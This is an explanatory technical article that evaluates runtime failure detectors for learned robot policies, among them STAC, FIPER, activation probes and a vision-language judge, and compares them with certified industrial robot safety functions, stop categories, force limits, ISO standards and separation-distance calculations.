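Many policies plan a sequence of actions, carry out the first part and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. Sentinel, an early guard for generative policies by Agia and colleagues, uses this overlap. Each plan covers 16 steps, of which the robot carries out 4 or 8, so the next plan shares 12 or 8 steps with it. Sentinel's first detector, STAC, draws a batch of plans each time and computes the statistical distance between the old and new batches over the shared steps. The distance is large if, for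 example, the robot plans to pass an obstacle on the left and a moment later plans to pass it on the right. STAC adds up these distances from the start of the run and raises an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold.

STAC detects erratic policies well, but a robot can also stall or head steadily for the wrong place while its plans agree perfectly. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC detected only 44% of them.

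Römer and colleagues later found a flaw in the running sum. It grows with time, and failed runs usually last longer than successful ones because they continue until the time limit. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from the length of the run, and the alarm comes late. Agia and colleagues reported that STAC had a balanced accuracy above 90% on a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a detector classifies correctly.) Römer and colleagues obtained 71% for STAC on runs from the same study, but they used different rules for summing the score and setting the threshold.

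### Internal activations

A guard with access to the policy's network can also read its activations, the intermediate values the network computes between image and action. A small classifier, called a probe, learns from recorded runs which activation patterns tend to come before a failure. Those runs must include failures, which FIPER and STAC don't require.

Mahato and Ren trained a probe on one layer of OpenVLA. In the runs with the covered image, it ranked the last 15 steps before a failure above other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. They set an alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from runs with an undisturbed image, which produced an average of 3.32 separate warnings per undisturbed run. Some may have been justified, since the policy failed in 43% of runs even with a clear view. Others are partly a result of the threshold, because about 5% of all steps in these runs lie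 above it by definition, so a long run is almost bound to contain several warnings.

AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare the dangerous moments are. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 steps come just before a failure, and that a threshold catches 27 of them while flagging 7% of the other steps. The detector is excellent by AUROC standards, but it produces 68 false warnings and only 27 correct ones. Mahato and Ren also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of correct warnings across thresholds. The probe scored only 0.352.

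The figure of 0.972 is probably too favourable. The training and test runs had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe was ranking steps from near-copies of its training runs. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. With altered colours, the policy did not fail once in 100 runs, so there were no failures to detect. This is odd, because the policy failed in 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images.

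A probe can also miss failures unlike those in its training data. If the glove and a cloth bag produce nearly the same activations, no probe can separate them.

### A second model as judge

Sentinel's second detector is a vision-language model that takes a video of the run so far, a description of the task and the elapsed time, and outputs whether the robot is still on course to finish. It is the only signal described here that compares the robot's behaviour with its task, so it has the best chance of catching a policy that is confidently wrong. In the tests where STAC alone caught 44% of failures, the two detectors together caught 93%, but the false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, they caught all 10 failures and raised a false alarm in one of 10 successful runs.

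The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, classified every run as a failure when it received a single image instead of a video. With video, it still missed 23% of the failures in the box-closing task, where the policy's errors were erratic and hard to see. It took 14 seconds on average to answer, and Agia and colleagues queried it only twice per run. They argue that a lack of progress needs no immediate response, which is reasonable for a robot that stalls but not for one that is closing its gripper on a hand. These figures come from 2024 models. A newer model may answer faster, but it would still have to distinguish the glove from a bag in the video.

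### Setting the threshold

Each of these scores needs a threshold, which conformal calibration sets from past runs so that the false alarm rate has a known upper bound. Suppose an engineer records 19 successful runs at the packing bin and notes the highest score in each. Sorted from lowest to highest, the last three values are 0.61, 0.66 and 0.83. For a false alarm rate of at most 10%, the engineer uses the 18th value, 0.66, as the threshold.

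The reasoning is a matter of counting. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two, and the chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%. In general, with $M$ calibration runs and a permitted false alarm rate $\delta$, the threshold is the value at position

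$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

A small number of runs can't support a strict bound. With ten runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula sets the threshold at the 11th of ten values, which doesn't exist. The lowest false-alarm rate that ten runs can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Sentinel and FIPER both used ten calibration runs for their tests on real robots, Sentinel with a target rate of 5% and FIPER with targets of 1% to 10%. The bound is also an average over all the sets of runs that the engineer might have recorded. With 19 runs and a target of 10%, the threshold has about a one-in-twelve chance of producing false alarms in more than 20% of successful runs.

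More importantly, the calculation uses only successful runs, so it gives no estimate of how many failures the guard will miss. A score that never rises before a failure can still satisfy the bound. Römer and colleagues point out that bounding missed failures would require data on failures, which they deliberately do not use.

The bound is no longer guaranteed when new runs differ from the calibration runs, because a new run's score is then not equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Suppose someone replaces the lamp above the bin and every score rises by 0.20, so the alarm sounds in any run that would previously have peaked above 0.46. If ten of the 19 calibration runs peaked above that level, the false alarm rate is around 50% instead of 10%. If a change lowers the scores instead, false alarms become rarer and the bound still holds, but the guard misses more failures and the engineer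 can't tell this from its log. Retraining the policy affects the scores unpredictably, because it changes the embeddings and activations the guard computes them from. The engineer has to record new runs and calibrate again.

### FIPER's results

FIPER raises an alarm only if its novelty and entropy scores exceed their thresholds at the same time. An unfamiliar image may be harmless, and scattered actions may be a passing hesitation, but the two together more often mean trouble. Römer and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks, with 300 to 800 runs each, and on two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair, with 20 runs each. In most runs, they altered the scene, for example with blocks of a different size or a rope twisted about its own axis.

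They compared the rule with an alternative that raises an alarm when either score is high, and they tried three kinds of threshold. A constant threshold works as in the example above. A conformal band follows the score's usual course during a run and adds a margin. A pointwise threshold sets a separate limit for each moment.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm (share of maximum run length) |
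|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both scores are high | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores are high | Pointwise | 92% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score is high | Conformal band | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either score is high | Pointwise | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The conformal bound doesn't cover the headline figure, the 92% in the third row, because a run has many moments and each brings another chance of a false alarm. With the thresholds that the bound does cover, FIPER missed 28% or 41% of failures, and its false alarm rates of 13% and 16% still exceeded the targets of 1% to 10% over which Römer and colleagues averaged. This excess doesn't contradict the bound, because most of the test runs took place in altered scenes, where the bound doesn't apply. Römer and colleagues also trained the novelty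 score on the runs they used for calibration, although a strict guarantee would need separate ones.

FIPER averaged 78% balanced accuracy, compared with 69% for the best of four earlier methods. It was not the most accurate on every task, and the benefit of combining two scores is less certain than it looks from the average. In the simulated tasks, entropy alone reached 65%, 73% and 71%, and adding the novelty score gave 66%, 73% and 71%. Nearly all the improvement came from the real tasks, especially the chair task, where accuracy rose from 80% to 96% on just 20 runs. For every method, Römer and colleagues used the test results to choose the threshold type and the number of steps to sum, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

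Whether a 35% false alarm rate is acceptable depends on how often the policy fails. In these tests the policy failed often, and in some tasks it failed more often than it succeeded. At a packing station where the policy succeeds in 950 of 1,000 runs, a guard with the same rates would catch 46 of the 50 failures but also flag about 330 successful runs. Seven out of eight alarms would be false, and people tend to stop responding when most alarms are false.

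### Calibrating for changed conditions

One remedy is to include changed conditions in the calibration. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAFECAST*, which builds on SAFE, an earlier guard that uses a probe on a VLA's activations and a threshold that varies over the run. They reran the policy with distracting objects added to the scene or the instruction reworded, and used these extra runs to train the probe and calibrate the threshold. They then tested the guard under stronger changes, including new objects, clutter and different lighting.

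The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. The last column gives the score of a detector that labels every run a failure.

| Policy and setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always "failure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
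| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST did better than SAFE in all four settings, but on the real arm with π0, a widely used VLA, both did worse than the detector that always predicts failure. That comparison is a little unfair, because more than half of those runs failed, which favors always predicting failure, and a guard that stops every run is useless. But the figures are averages over target false alarm rates from 10% to 90%, and no factory would accept most of those rates. At the 10% target, the F1 score with π0 on the real arm was 0.17 for SAFE and 0.30 for SAFECAST. If at least half of its alarms were correct, a guard with a score of 0.30 caught only about a fifth of the failures.

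(Rajaprakash and colleagues also report areas under the curve as low as 0.26. These are not ordinary AUROC values, since their curve covers only the false alarm rates that the chosen targets happen to produce. A figure below 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the score ranks runs worse than chance.)

In simulation, a larger mix of changes to lighting, textures and wording generally gave worse results than distracting objects and paraphrases alone. The engineer has to guess which changes will occur, and Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the guard may still do badly under changes outside the calibration set. They also say that their method does not restore the formal guarantee.

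### Task failure and physical harm

In all these tests, a run fails if the robot doesn't complete its task. The pushing task fails if the T-shaped block covers less than 90% of its target, and the pretzel task fails if the rope doesn't cross itself three times. Neither failure hurts anyone, yet a run in which an arm packed every bottle correctly but struck the worker's wrist on the way would count as a success. Even a perfect predictor of task failure would raise no alarm during that run.

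*How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026), a study of motor commands, shows how far the two can diverge. Gupta ran three policies in simulation for 450 episodes in total. VQ-BeT picks its movements from a learned set of discrete options, Diffusion Policy forms them gradually from noise, and ACT outputs them in short sequences. The first two pushed the T-shaped block, and ACT passed a cube between two arms with 14 joints in total. Gupta's toolkit, SafeContract, uses only the policy's output commands, so it works with any policy. The table gives the AUROC of three simple measures as predictors of task failure, computed on 100 runs of the pushing task and 50 of the cube task.

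| Measure | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction reversals | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk (abruptness of movement) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Speed limit violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Direction reversals predicted failure for all three policies, presumably because a robot that keeps changing direction is making no progress. The estimates are rough, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 0.99 for ACT. Speed violations barely predicted failure. For Diffusion Policy, runs with more violations were slightly more likely to succeed, which Gupta attributes to larger and more decisive movements in successful runs. ACT failed in 19 of 50 runs through what Gupta calls "*wrong* actions that happen to look physically valid". Some of these failures showed up as reversals. But a robot that moves smoothly to the wrong object reverses no more than one that moves to the right object,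 and Gupta accepts that a monitor that checks only actions cannot detect this.

Gupta advises against using speed violations as the main signal of failure, and the data support that advice. A speed limit can still improve safety, because it caps the energy of an impact without having to predict anything. An arm limited to 0.25 m/s carries at most one sixteenth of the kinetic energy it would have at 1 m/s, whether the policy is reaching for a bottle or for the glove.

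However, the limit has to be set with injury in mind. SafeContract sets each joint's limit at the 99th percentile of its movements in the demonstrations, which reflects what is usual for the task, so fast demonstrations produce a high limit. Enforcing the limits reduced task success by 1 to 6 percentage points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the largest, a drop from 31 to 28 successes in 50 runs of ACT, comes from a test too small to rule out a real loss.

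### Warning early enough

An alarm prevents harm only if it leaves enough time to respond:

$$t_{\text{alarm}} + t_{\text{response}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

A score can separate failed runs from successful ones perfectly and still violate this condition in every run. Gupta computed the reversal rate over whole runs, including the part after the task had gone wrong, so the 0.93 for VQ-BeT does not show whether a warning would have come in time. The robot's back-and-forth movement may even be a result of the failure. Agia and colleagues say that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not predict them.

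Römer and colleagues do aim at prediction, and they propose a measure that rewards earlier alarms. However, they count time from the start of the run, as a share of the maximum length. In the chair task, FIPER's alarm came on average at about the sixth step, or 27% of the 22-step maximum. The average run lasted only eight steps, and the result does not show how far the chair had already turned when the alarm came. Requiring both scores to be high also delays the alarm, since it has to wait for the slower one. Across the five tasks, novelty alone raised its alarm after 18% of the maximum length and entropy alone after 25%, compared with 30% for the combination.

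Mahato and Ren measure warning time backwards from the failure, which is closer to the usable warning time. But their software sets the time of failure by rules that nobody has checked by hand, such as a dropped object or 25 steps without progress, and uses the time limit if no rule applies. A warning 15 steps before the time limit may come long after it was too late to save the task. For a deployment test, they recommend new starting positions and seeds, a threshold set on separate data, and direct measurements of false alarms, misses and usable warning time.

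For physical harm, such a test would also have to record when the robot first touches a person or can no longer avoid doing so. None of these studies uses that moment as its reference. At the bin, the time available runs from the first movement towards the glove until the gripper closes. If the policy mistakes the glove for a bag throughout, the score may not rise in that time.

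## Stops, speed limits and force limits

The certified safety functions inside an industrial robot use the arm's speed, position and force, which sensors in its joints can measure. They work the same way whatever the policy gets wrong, even if it mistakes a hand for a bag and its uncertainty score stays low. Most of them end by stopping the arm.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop by what happens to the motor power. (These stop categories are unrelated to the fault-tolerance categories of ISO 13849-1.) Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page by a maker of collaborative arms, describes them as follows:

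| Stop category | Motor power while the robot slows down | Motor power at standstill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | Off |
| 1 | On | Off |
| 2 | On | On |

A category 0 stop cuts power to the arm, so the controller can no longer steer it and it can leave its planned path. The mechanical brakes alone have to stop it. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a page for users of its drives, warns people to stay out of the area while an axis coasts down.

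In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the arm before they lose power. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a page from ABB's manual for its IRC5 robot controller, puts the delay before the power cut at about one second. The braking is less dependable than the power cut, and Schneider Electric describes the braking phase as not safety-relevant. If the braking fails, a tool moving at 1 m/s can travel a metre in that second, unless the drive monitors the braking and cuts the power early.

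After a category 2 stop, the motors hold the arm in place. A monitored standstill adds a safety function that checks whether the arm stays there and triggers an immediate stop if it moves. According to OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety regulator, this arrangement keeps the power on, reduces wear on the contactors, and lets the robot resume without a restart button once sensors confirm that everyone has left. By contrast, when a guard commands the arm to stand still, no certified function checks that it does not move.

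### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

The previous edition of the robot standard, from 2011, required PL d and Category 3 for safety-related control functions in general. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition largely drops this blanket rule. An annex to its second part lists almost every conceivable safety function of a robot application, each with an intended result and a default performance level. These are four of them:

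| Function | What triggers or activates it | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person presses the button | PL c |
| Protective stop | A protective device, such as a light curtain, detects someone | PL d |
| Enabling function | A person inside the cell releases a hand-held switch or squeezes it too hard | PL d |
| Reduced speed | A mode that limits the robot to 250 mm/s or less | PL d |

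A designer can depart from a default, but only with a more comprehensive risk assessment and more documentation.

Nelson Shea (2025) says in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the first part of the standard, which covers the robot itself, now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition. She led the committee and works for Universal Robots. She says the main change is that the standard now states requirements that careful readers previously had to infer. This makes it easier to compare a guard with a certified function, because the function has a name, a result and a level.

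The new edition also divides industrial robots into two classes. Class I covers arms so weak that they pose no significant hazard by themselves, and their control functions usually need only PL b. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the standard specifies a maximum-force test for this class. All others are Class II. The class describes only the arm, not what it holds, and OSHA warns that even robots with a 3-kilogram payload can be part of very dangerous applications.

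The Official Journal of the European Union listed the standard under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer who follows the standard can now presume that the robot meets the legal requirements it covers. Nelson Shea expected the 2011 edition to lapse in spring 2027.

The functions inside the robot also include position limits, which keep the arm within a permitted range of joint angles or a permitted region of space. An arm keeps moving for some distance after it reaches a limit, and OSHA's definition of the restricted space includes that distance. If the bin arm can travel 0.25 metres while stopping, a limit that protects a walkway has to lie at least 0.25 metres in front of it.

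### Power and force limiting

Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps it below the level of injury. OSHA describes two ways to do this. One is to build an arm with so little payload or speed that it can't do harm, which leaves no control function for a guard to replace. The other is to add a safety function that, for example, detects contact with torque sensors in every joint and then slows or stops the arm.

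The limits depend on whether the person can move away, so they differ between transient contact, where the arm knocks a hand aside, and quasi-static contact, where it traps the hand against something. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for collaborative robots whose content ISO moved into ISO 10218 in 2025, sets limits for 29 parts of the body at the point where pain begins. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, calculated limits for the same 29 parts from studies of over 100 people, using a pendulum for impacts and a pressure probe for pinching. The gripper manufacturer Robotiq gives the specification's maximum for a finger as 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms.

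A simple model shows why trapping is worse than pushing. It treats the hand as a spring of stiffness $k$, which the arm compresses until the two stop moving relative to each other. At an impact speed $v$, the peak force is

$$F = v\sqrt{k\mu}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_{\text{arm}}\,m_{\text{hand}}}{m_{\text{arm}}+m_{\text{hand}}}$$

Suppose the moving part of the arm has a mass of 5 kg, the hand 0.6 kg, and the stiffness is 75 N/mm. At the reduced speed of 0.25 m/s, a free hand experiences about 50 newtons. If the hand is resting on a table, it cannot move away, so $\mu$ rises to the full 5 kg and the force to 153 newtons. An arm that keeps to the reduced speed can therefore still exceed the force limit, and the designer here would have to lower the speed to just under 0.23 m/s.

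In the trapped case, the force peaks about 13 milliseconds after first contact. A camera that takes 30 images a second delivers one every 33 milliseconds, so a guard that relies on it can't respond before the peak. Even torque sensors leave little time to brake. The designer controls the first peak mainly by setting the arm's speed, and the sensors limit how hard and how long the arm keeps pushing.

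A learned policy complicates this calculation. OSHA says the integrator, the company that assembles the cell, should work out the permitted speed from the moving mass plus the tool and workpiece, and then measure the contact forces. The user should recheck the settings if the workpiece changes, which happens with every grasp at the packing bin. A 3 kg bottle in the gripper raises the peak force on a trapped hand from about 140 to about 178 newtons at the same speed. The designer has to set the speed for the heaviest and most awkwardly shaped object that the policy might pick up, including objects it picks up by mistake.

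Force limiting is also not enough to protect the head and neck, where the specification does not allow impacts, according to slides by Fraunhofer IFF. If a worker may bend over the bin, the designer needs a separate safeguard to keep the arm away from their head.

### Can a guard do the same job?

A guard can issue most of the same commands as a certified safety function, including commands to stop the arm, slow it down or keep it out of a region. The two differ mainly in what happens when something breaks.

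Safety circuits usually let the motors have power only while the safety controller keeps a signal switched on, so a cut cable or a failed controller stops the arm. If a guard instead has to send a request to stop the arm, and its computer crashes, no request arrives and the arm may keep moving. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, describes a similar case in which radio interference blocks an emergency stop command to a warehouse robot, and nothing on the robot checks for missing commands.

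An engineer can make the guard send a regular signal to a device that cuts the power if the signal stops. This is worth doing, but the device is then the safety function and needs its own assessment. It also won't detect a guard that keeps sending the signal while analysing a frozen camera image.

The emergency stop is also hard to replace because a person decides when to use it. People press the button for reasons that nobody programmed, such as a strange noise or a colleague's shout. A guard may stop the arm before anyone reaches the button, but it does not let a worker stop the arm when the guard has detected no problem.

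A guard can limit speed by trimming the policy's commands, as SafeContract does, while the certified function measures the joints' actual speed. If a faulty drive runs faster than its command, a guard that checks only commands won't detect the fault. OSHA states the general rule that when safety depends on a speed, a safety function should monitor that speed. The same applies to position limits, although a guard, unlike a fixed limit, can move the boundary when someone puts a crate down beside the bin.

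A force limit also has the advantage of working without interpreting the situation. The torque sensors register the same contact whether the policy mistook the glove for a bag or the worker stumbled into the arm. A guard that tries to prevent the contact must first recognise the mistake or the stumble.

So a guard cannot replace any of these functions where the risk assessment relies on them. It can only request a stop or lower the speed before they have to act.

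### Fewer demands on the stop

If the policy drives the arm into a certified limit, the robot stops and someone may have to reset it. A guard that slows the arm just before the limit avoids the interruption. Avoiding stops matters for safety as well as output, because workers have a reason to bypass a device that keeps stopping production.

A guard can also make harm from a failed stop less likely. Suppose it parks the arm before nine out of ten reaches into the bin. Only the tenth reach then depends on the light curtain's stop alone. The stop might fail because a relay has welded shut, and the guard because it misread an image. These causes are largely unrelated, so the two layers will often fail at different times. The guard therefore lowers the real risk, but the designer is not allowed to count it, so the required performance level stays the same.

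A drawback of rarely needing a certified stop is that a fault in it can go unnoticed for a long time. If the relay welds shut, nobody finds out until the stop is next needed, which could be six months later. In a cell with a good guard, the engineer therefore has to schedule tests of the stop rather than rely on daily use to reveal faults.

### Graded slowing

A guard can choose responses between full speed and a stop. Negri, who heads Amazon Robotics' robot safety centre, proposes this for mobile robots that carry shelves at up to 2 m/s. His baseline design either runs normally or makes an emergency stop. He adds a supervisor that checks for unfamiliar inputs, gradual changes in the data, and failing sensors, then responds in proportion to the risk. The robot must stay at or below 1.0 m/s within 2 metres of a person and 0.5 m/s within 1 metre. When the supervisor detects unfamiliar input,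 it must slow the robot to 0.5 m/s within two seconds.

A robot that slows evenly from 2.0 to 0.5 m/s over those two seconds travels 2.5 metres. If a person is standing 2 metres away when the supervisor raises the alarm, the robot can reach them before it finishes slowing. Graded slowing therefore suits a gradual loss of reliability, such as one caused by a dirty sensor. For a person within braking distance, Negri separately requires the controller to issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds of detection in 95% of cases, and within 150 milliseconds in every case.

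The supervisor can also create hazards. In one of Negri's examples, a robot starts moving again because its perception confidence has recovered, while a person is still 0.8 metres away. He aims for fewer than 2% of interventions to introduce a new hazard. At 50 interventions a day, a robot could meet that target and still have nearly one new hazard a day. These numbers are goals rather than results, and in March 2026 Amazon had not yet scheduled a pilot with ten robots.

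Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* makes a broader case for graded responses. Nathan Bivans, who wrote it, is chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which has a commercial interest in robot safety systems. He argues that today's safety layers have too little information about the robot's surroundings, so they assume the worst case and restrict harmless behaviour. That is a fair description, but the worst-case assumption also keeps these layers effective when the information about the surroundings is wrong. A guard adds protection if it slows the robot earlier than the certified layer would, but if it lets the robot go faster because the area looks empty, it reduces the safety margin and needs the same evidence as the function whose limit it relaxes.

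### Hazards without speed or force

The policy might tip an open bottle of oil while moving at 0.1 m/s and touching nobody. Every speed and force function would permit this, yet OSHA lists spills among the causes of slips. A camera-based guard could recognise the tilted bottle, return it upright and call someone to clean the floor. Or's argument that classical robot safety does not fully cover learned policies is most convincing here. The guard has no certified function to replace, so even an imperfect one is an improvement.

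Force limits are harder to apply to sharp objects. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Nelson Shea asks whether a force-limited robot is acceptable if its job is to handle a knife. Force alone doesn't settle this, because pressure also depends on the contact area. A 10-newton push through a blade edge 20 millimetres long and 0.1 millimetres wide produces 500 N/cm², while a 140-newton push through 4 square centimetres of flat plastic produces 35 N/cm². Fraunhofer IFF's slides describe the specification's force values as intended for blunt contact and its pressure values for semi-sharp contact, so neither set fits a blade.

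A guard that recognises knives could block the grasp or keep the blade pointing away from people, but it will miss some knives, such as one half-hidden under a cloth. If knives can end up in the bin, the designer has to remove them beforehand or keep people away from the moving arm. The guard can be used as an extra precaution.

### When stopping is dangerous

A fixed arm with an empty gripper is usually safe when it stands still without power. It is less clearly safe when it is holding a crate in the air, because many grippers use compressed air and some lose their grip when the supply fails. The 2025 standard introduces a "normal stop" for occasions such as the end of a shift, and IBF Solutions explains that the robot should carry it out without unintentionally releasing the load. The normal stop is also meant to discourage people from using the emergency stop as an off switch. For emergencies,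 a mechanical solution is better, such as a gripper with springs that hold it shut.

A stop can also prolong an injury. OSHA describes an accident in which a worker entered a cell during automatic operation and a robot pinned them between the back of its arm and a post. If the arm stops in that position, its brakes may keep the person trapped until rescuers release them by hand or drive the arm back. A guard could try to reverse the movement, but it would have to determine which direction frees the person. A six-joint arm can free a person's chest and crush their hand in the same motion. Preventing the trap is more reliable. In this accident, OSHA points to the badly placed post and to fencing that let the worker in without stopping the robot.

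A robot that balances on two legs needs power to stay upright. Bivans argues that a category 0 stop on a walking humanoid can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted it. The tip of a stiff 1.6-metre pole that topples from standing hits the floor at $\sqrt{3gh}$, almost 7 m/s. A limp robot would fold at the knees and land more slowly, but force limits in its arms would not soften the fall. Brandt, in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, regards a fall by any such robot weighing more than 30 kilograms as a physical danger. He has a commercial interest as chief technology officer of Universal Robots, whose arms compete with humanoids for factory work, but that doesn't change the mechanics of a fall.

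The humanoid could crouch or sit down before it cuts the power, but its battery, motors, sensors and balance software must keep working until it is down. Its designer therefore has to treat the balance software as part of the safety function, and Brandt notes that the required level can reach PL e in some settings. Because cutting the power is no longer enough by itself, more software needs certification, and an uncertified guard is still not an adequate substitute.

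No published ISO standard covers industrial robots that need power to stay balanced. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and the service robot standard does not cover industrial settings. ISO is now writing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation. A second part, on integrating these robots into applications, is to follow.

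The project was approved in May 2025 and has a 36-month schedule. According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin of the US automation association A3 said the target for publication was about May 2028, which she called fast for such work. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, which takes part in the working group, says the committee's review will be followed by a wider round of comments and voting across ISO, then final approval. Until then, a manufacturer has to justify its choice of safe state without a dedicated standard.

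### Approved exit states

The same problem arises whenever a guard rejects an action halfway through a task. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2 November 2026), an article in the trade magazine Automation World, proposes that engineers define approved exit states in advance, which are the conditions the robot should reach when it loses permission to continue. Losing permission differs from a fault or a hazard because the robot may be working perfectly and the action may be safe.

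At the bin, the right exit depends on what the arm is doing. Before a grasp, it can stop. If it is carrying a bottle, it might first set the bottle down at the nearest clear spot. The choice is harder if the gripper has just closed on something soft. It should open if it is holding a hand, but not if it is holding a bag of glass jars above someone's feet, so the right exit may depend on the same recognition that failed. In that case, a designer can only limit the damage in advance, with a weak grip and a low carrying height.

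Some exits may already exist. Gill-Lakhowal mentions the standard states that PackML defines for packaging machines and ISA-88 defines for batch processes, and the positions that valves and other parts take when they lose power. Engineers should check that these cover every step of the robot's task, and record who approved each exit and how long a withdrawal of permission takes to reach the actuator.

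Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the plan by withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved exit. Covering short phases this way takes many tests. If the gripper spends 0.2 seconds of a ten-second cycle releasing a bottle, a random withdrawal has a 2% chance of falling in that phase. It takes about 150 withdrawals for a 95% chance of hitting the phase at least once, so engineers should also aim some tests at the moments they consider most dangerous.

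The certified stop has priority over any exit the guard has begun. If a worker interrupts the light curtain while the arm is setting down a bottle, the arm stops where it is. The gripper must therefore be able to hold the bottle safely at every point along the arm's path.

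## Fences, scanners and separation distances

A certified stop takes time, and a person can keep moving towards the robot while it brakes. Workspace guarding either keeps people out or detects them far enough away for the robot to stop before they reach it.

### Fences, gates, light curtains and scanners

A fence protects people without having to detect them. It must stand beyond the arm's reach or be strong enough to withstand the arm, and its openings must be too small or too far from the hazard for anyone to reach through. Inside such a fence, the policy can command any movement without the arm hitting someone outside. A solid fence also stops flying objects. For example, a bottle released from a gripper swinging at 2 m/s, 1.5 metres above the floor, lands about 1.1 metres away.

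A fence usually has a gate because people have to get in to clear jams. Opening an interlocked gate trips a switch that triggers a protective stop, and some gates also have a lock that holds them shut until the arm has stopped. If the gate closes behind a worker, the switch can't detect that anyone is inside, so the robot should restart only after someone who can see the whole cell presses a reset button.

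A light curtain across the opening can replace the gate. A laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat area, usually just above the floor, and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Anything inside its protective field triggers a stop, and many scanners have a second field further out that only slows the robot. Unlike a curtain, a scanner keeps detecting someone who stays in the field, but it detects their legs and not a hand stretched out above the beam.

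Gates, light curtains and scanners, unlike fences, protect people only if the robot arm stops before someone reaches it, so the designer has to place them far enough from the arm.

### The separation distance

Chris Soranno, who manages safety standards at the sensor maker SICK, explains the aim in SICK's *From theory to safe implementation*: nobody should be able to reach a hazard before it is under control. Suppose a person enters the detection zone at speed $K$ and the dangerous movement ends $T$ seconds later. The person covers a distance of $K \cdot T$ in that time. Part of the body may also be past the detection zone before the device responds, for example when fingers slip between two beams. The designer adds an allowance $C$ for this reach:

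$$S = K \cdot T + C$$

$T$ covers the whole chain, from the sensor's response through the safety controller to the arm's standstill.

ISO 13855 is the standard for this calculation, and its 2024 edition changed some of the terms. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a page by a maker of safety equipment, gives the new formula as

$$S = (K \cdot T) + D_{DS} + Z$$

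$D_{DS}$ replaces $C$. The trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation explains that designers now determine it by considering how a person could reach over, through or under the device. $Z$ adds distance for factors specific to the installation, such as a sensor's measurement error. $K$ is 2,000 mm/s for arms and hands and 1,600 mm/s for walking. If the result at 2,000 mm/s exceeds 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with 1,600 mm/s, but the distance must then be at least 500 mm. In all cases, the separation distance must be at least 100 mm.

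The invented specification for the packing bin allows the arm 400 milliseconds to stop after the beam is interrupted. For a curtain that detects anything at least 30 mm thick, the previous edition's formula, $8(d-14)$ millimetres, gives a reach allowance of 128 mm. Without supplements, the required distance is 928 mm at the higher speed, so the designer may use the lower speed, which gives 768 mm. A curtain directly across the bin's opening is therefore adequate only if the arm stays at least that far behind it or stops much faster.

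Moving the curtain outwards creates a gap where a worker can stand without interrupting a beam. A scanner can cover that gap. The ISO 13855 distances don't apply to the scanner if it only has to detect that somebody is still there, because ISO excludes devices used solely for presence sensing.

When a scanner has to stop the arm for someone walking up, its field must begin farther from the hazard than the curtain does, because a hand can be well ahead of the ankle that the scanner detects. For a field 200 mm above the floor, the previous edition added 1,120 mm to the distance. With the same 400 milliseconds, the field has to begin 1,760 mm from the hazard. The new edition replaces this part of the calculation with fixed values.

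These distances leave some risk even when every device works. The previous edition did not consider running, jumping or falling (ISO, 2010). A worker running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 metres in 400 milliseconds, almost twice the 0.64 metres in the calculation. The 2024 edition also doesn't cover ejected objects.

### How much distance a slow monitor costs

Every delay in the chain adds to the separation distance. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a monitor adds 1.6 metres if it takes 1 second to respond and 0.16 metres if it takes 0.1 seconds. At the bin, the slower monitor would increase the distance from 0.77 to 2.37 metres, which is too far away for a person to reach into the bin.

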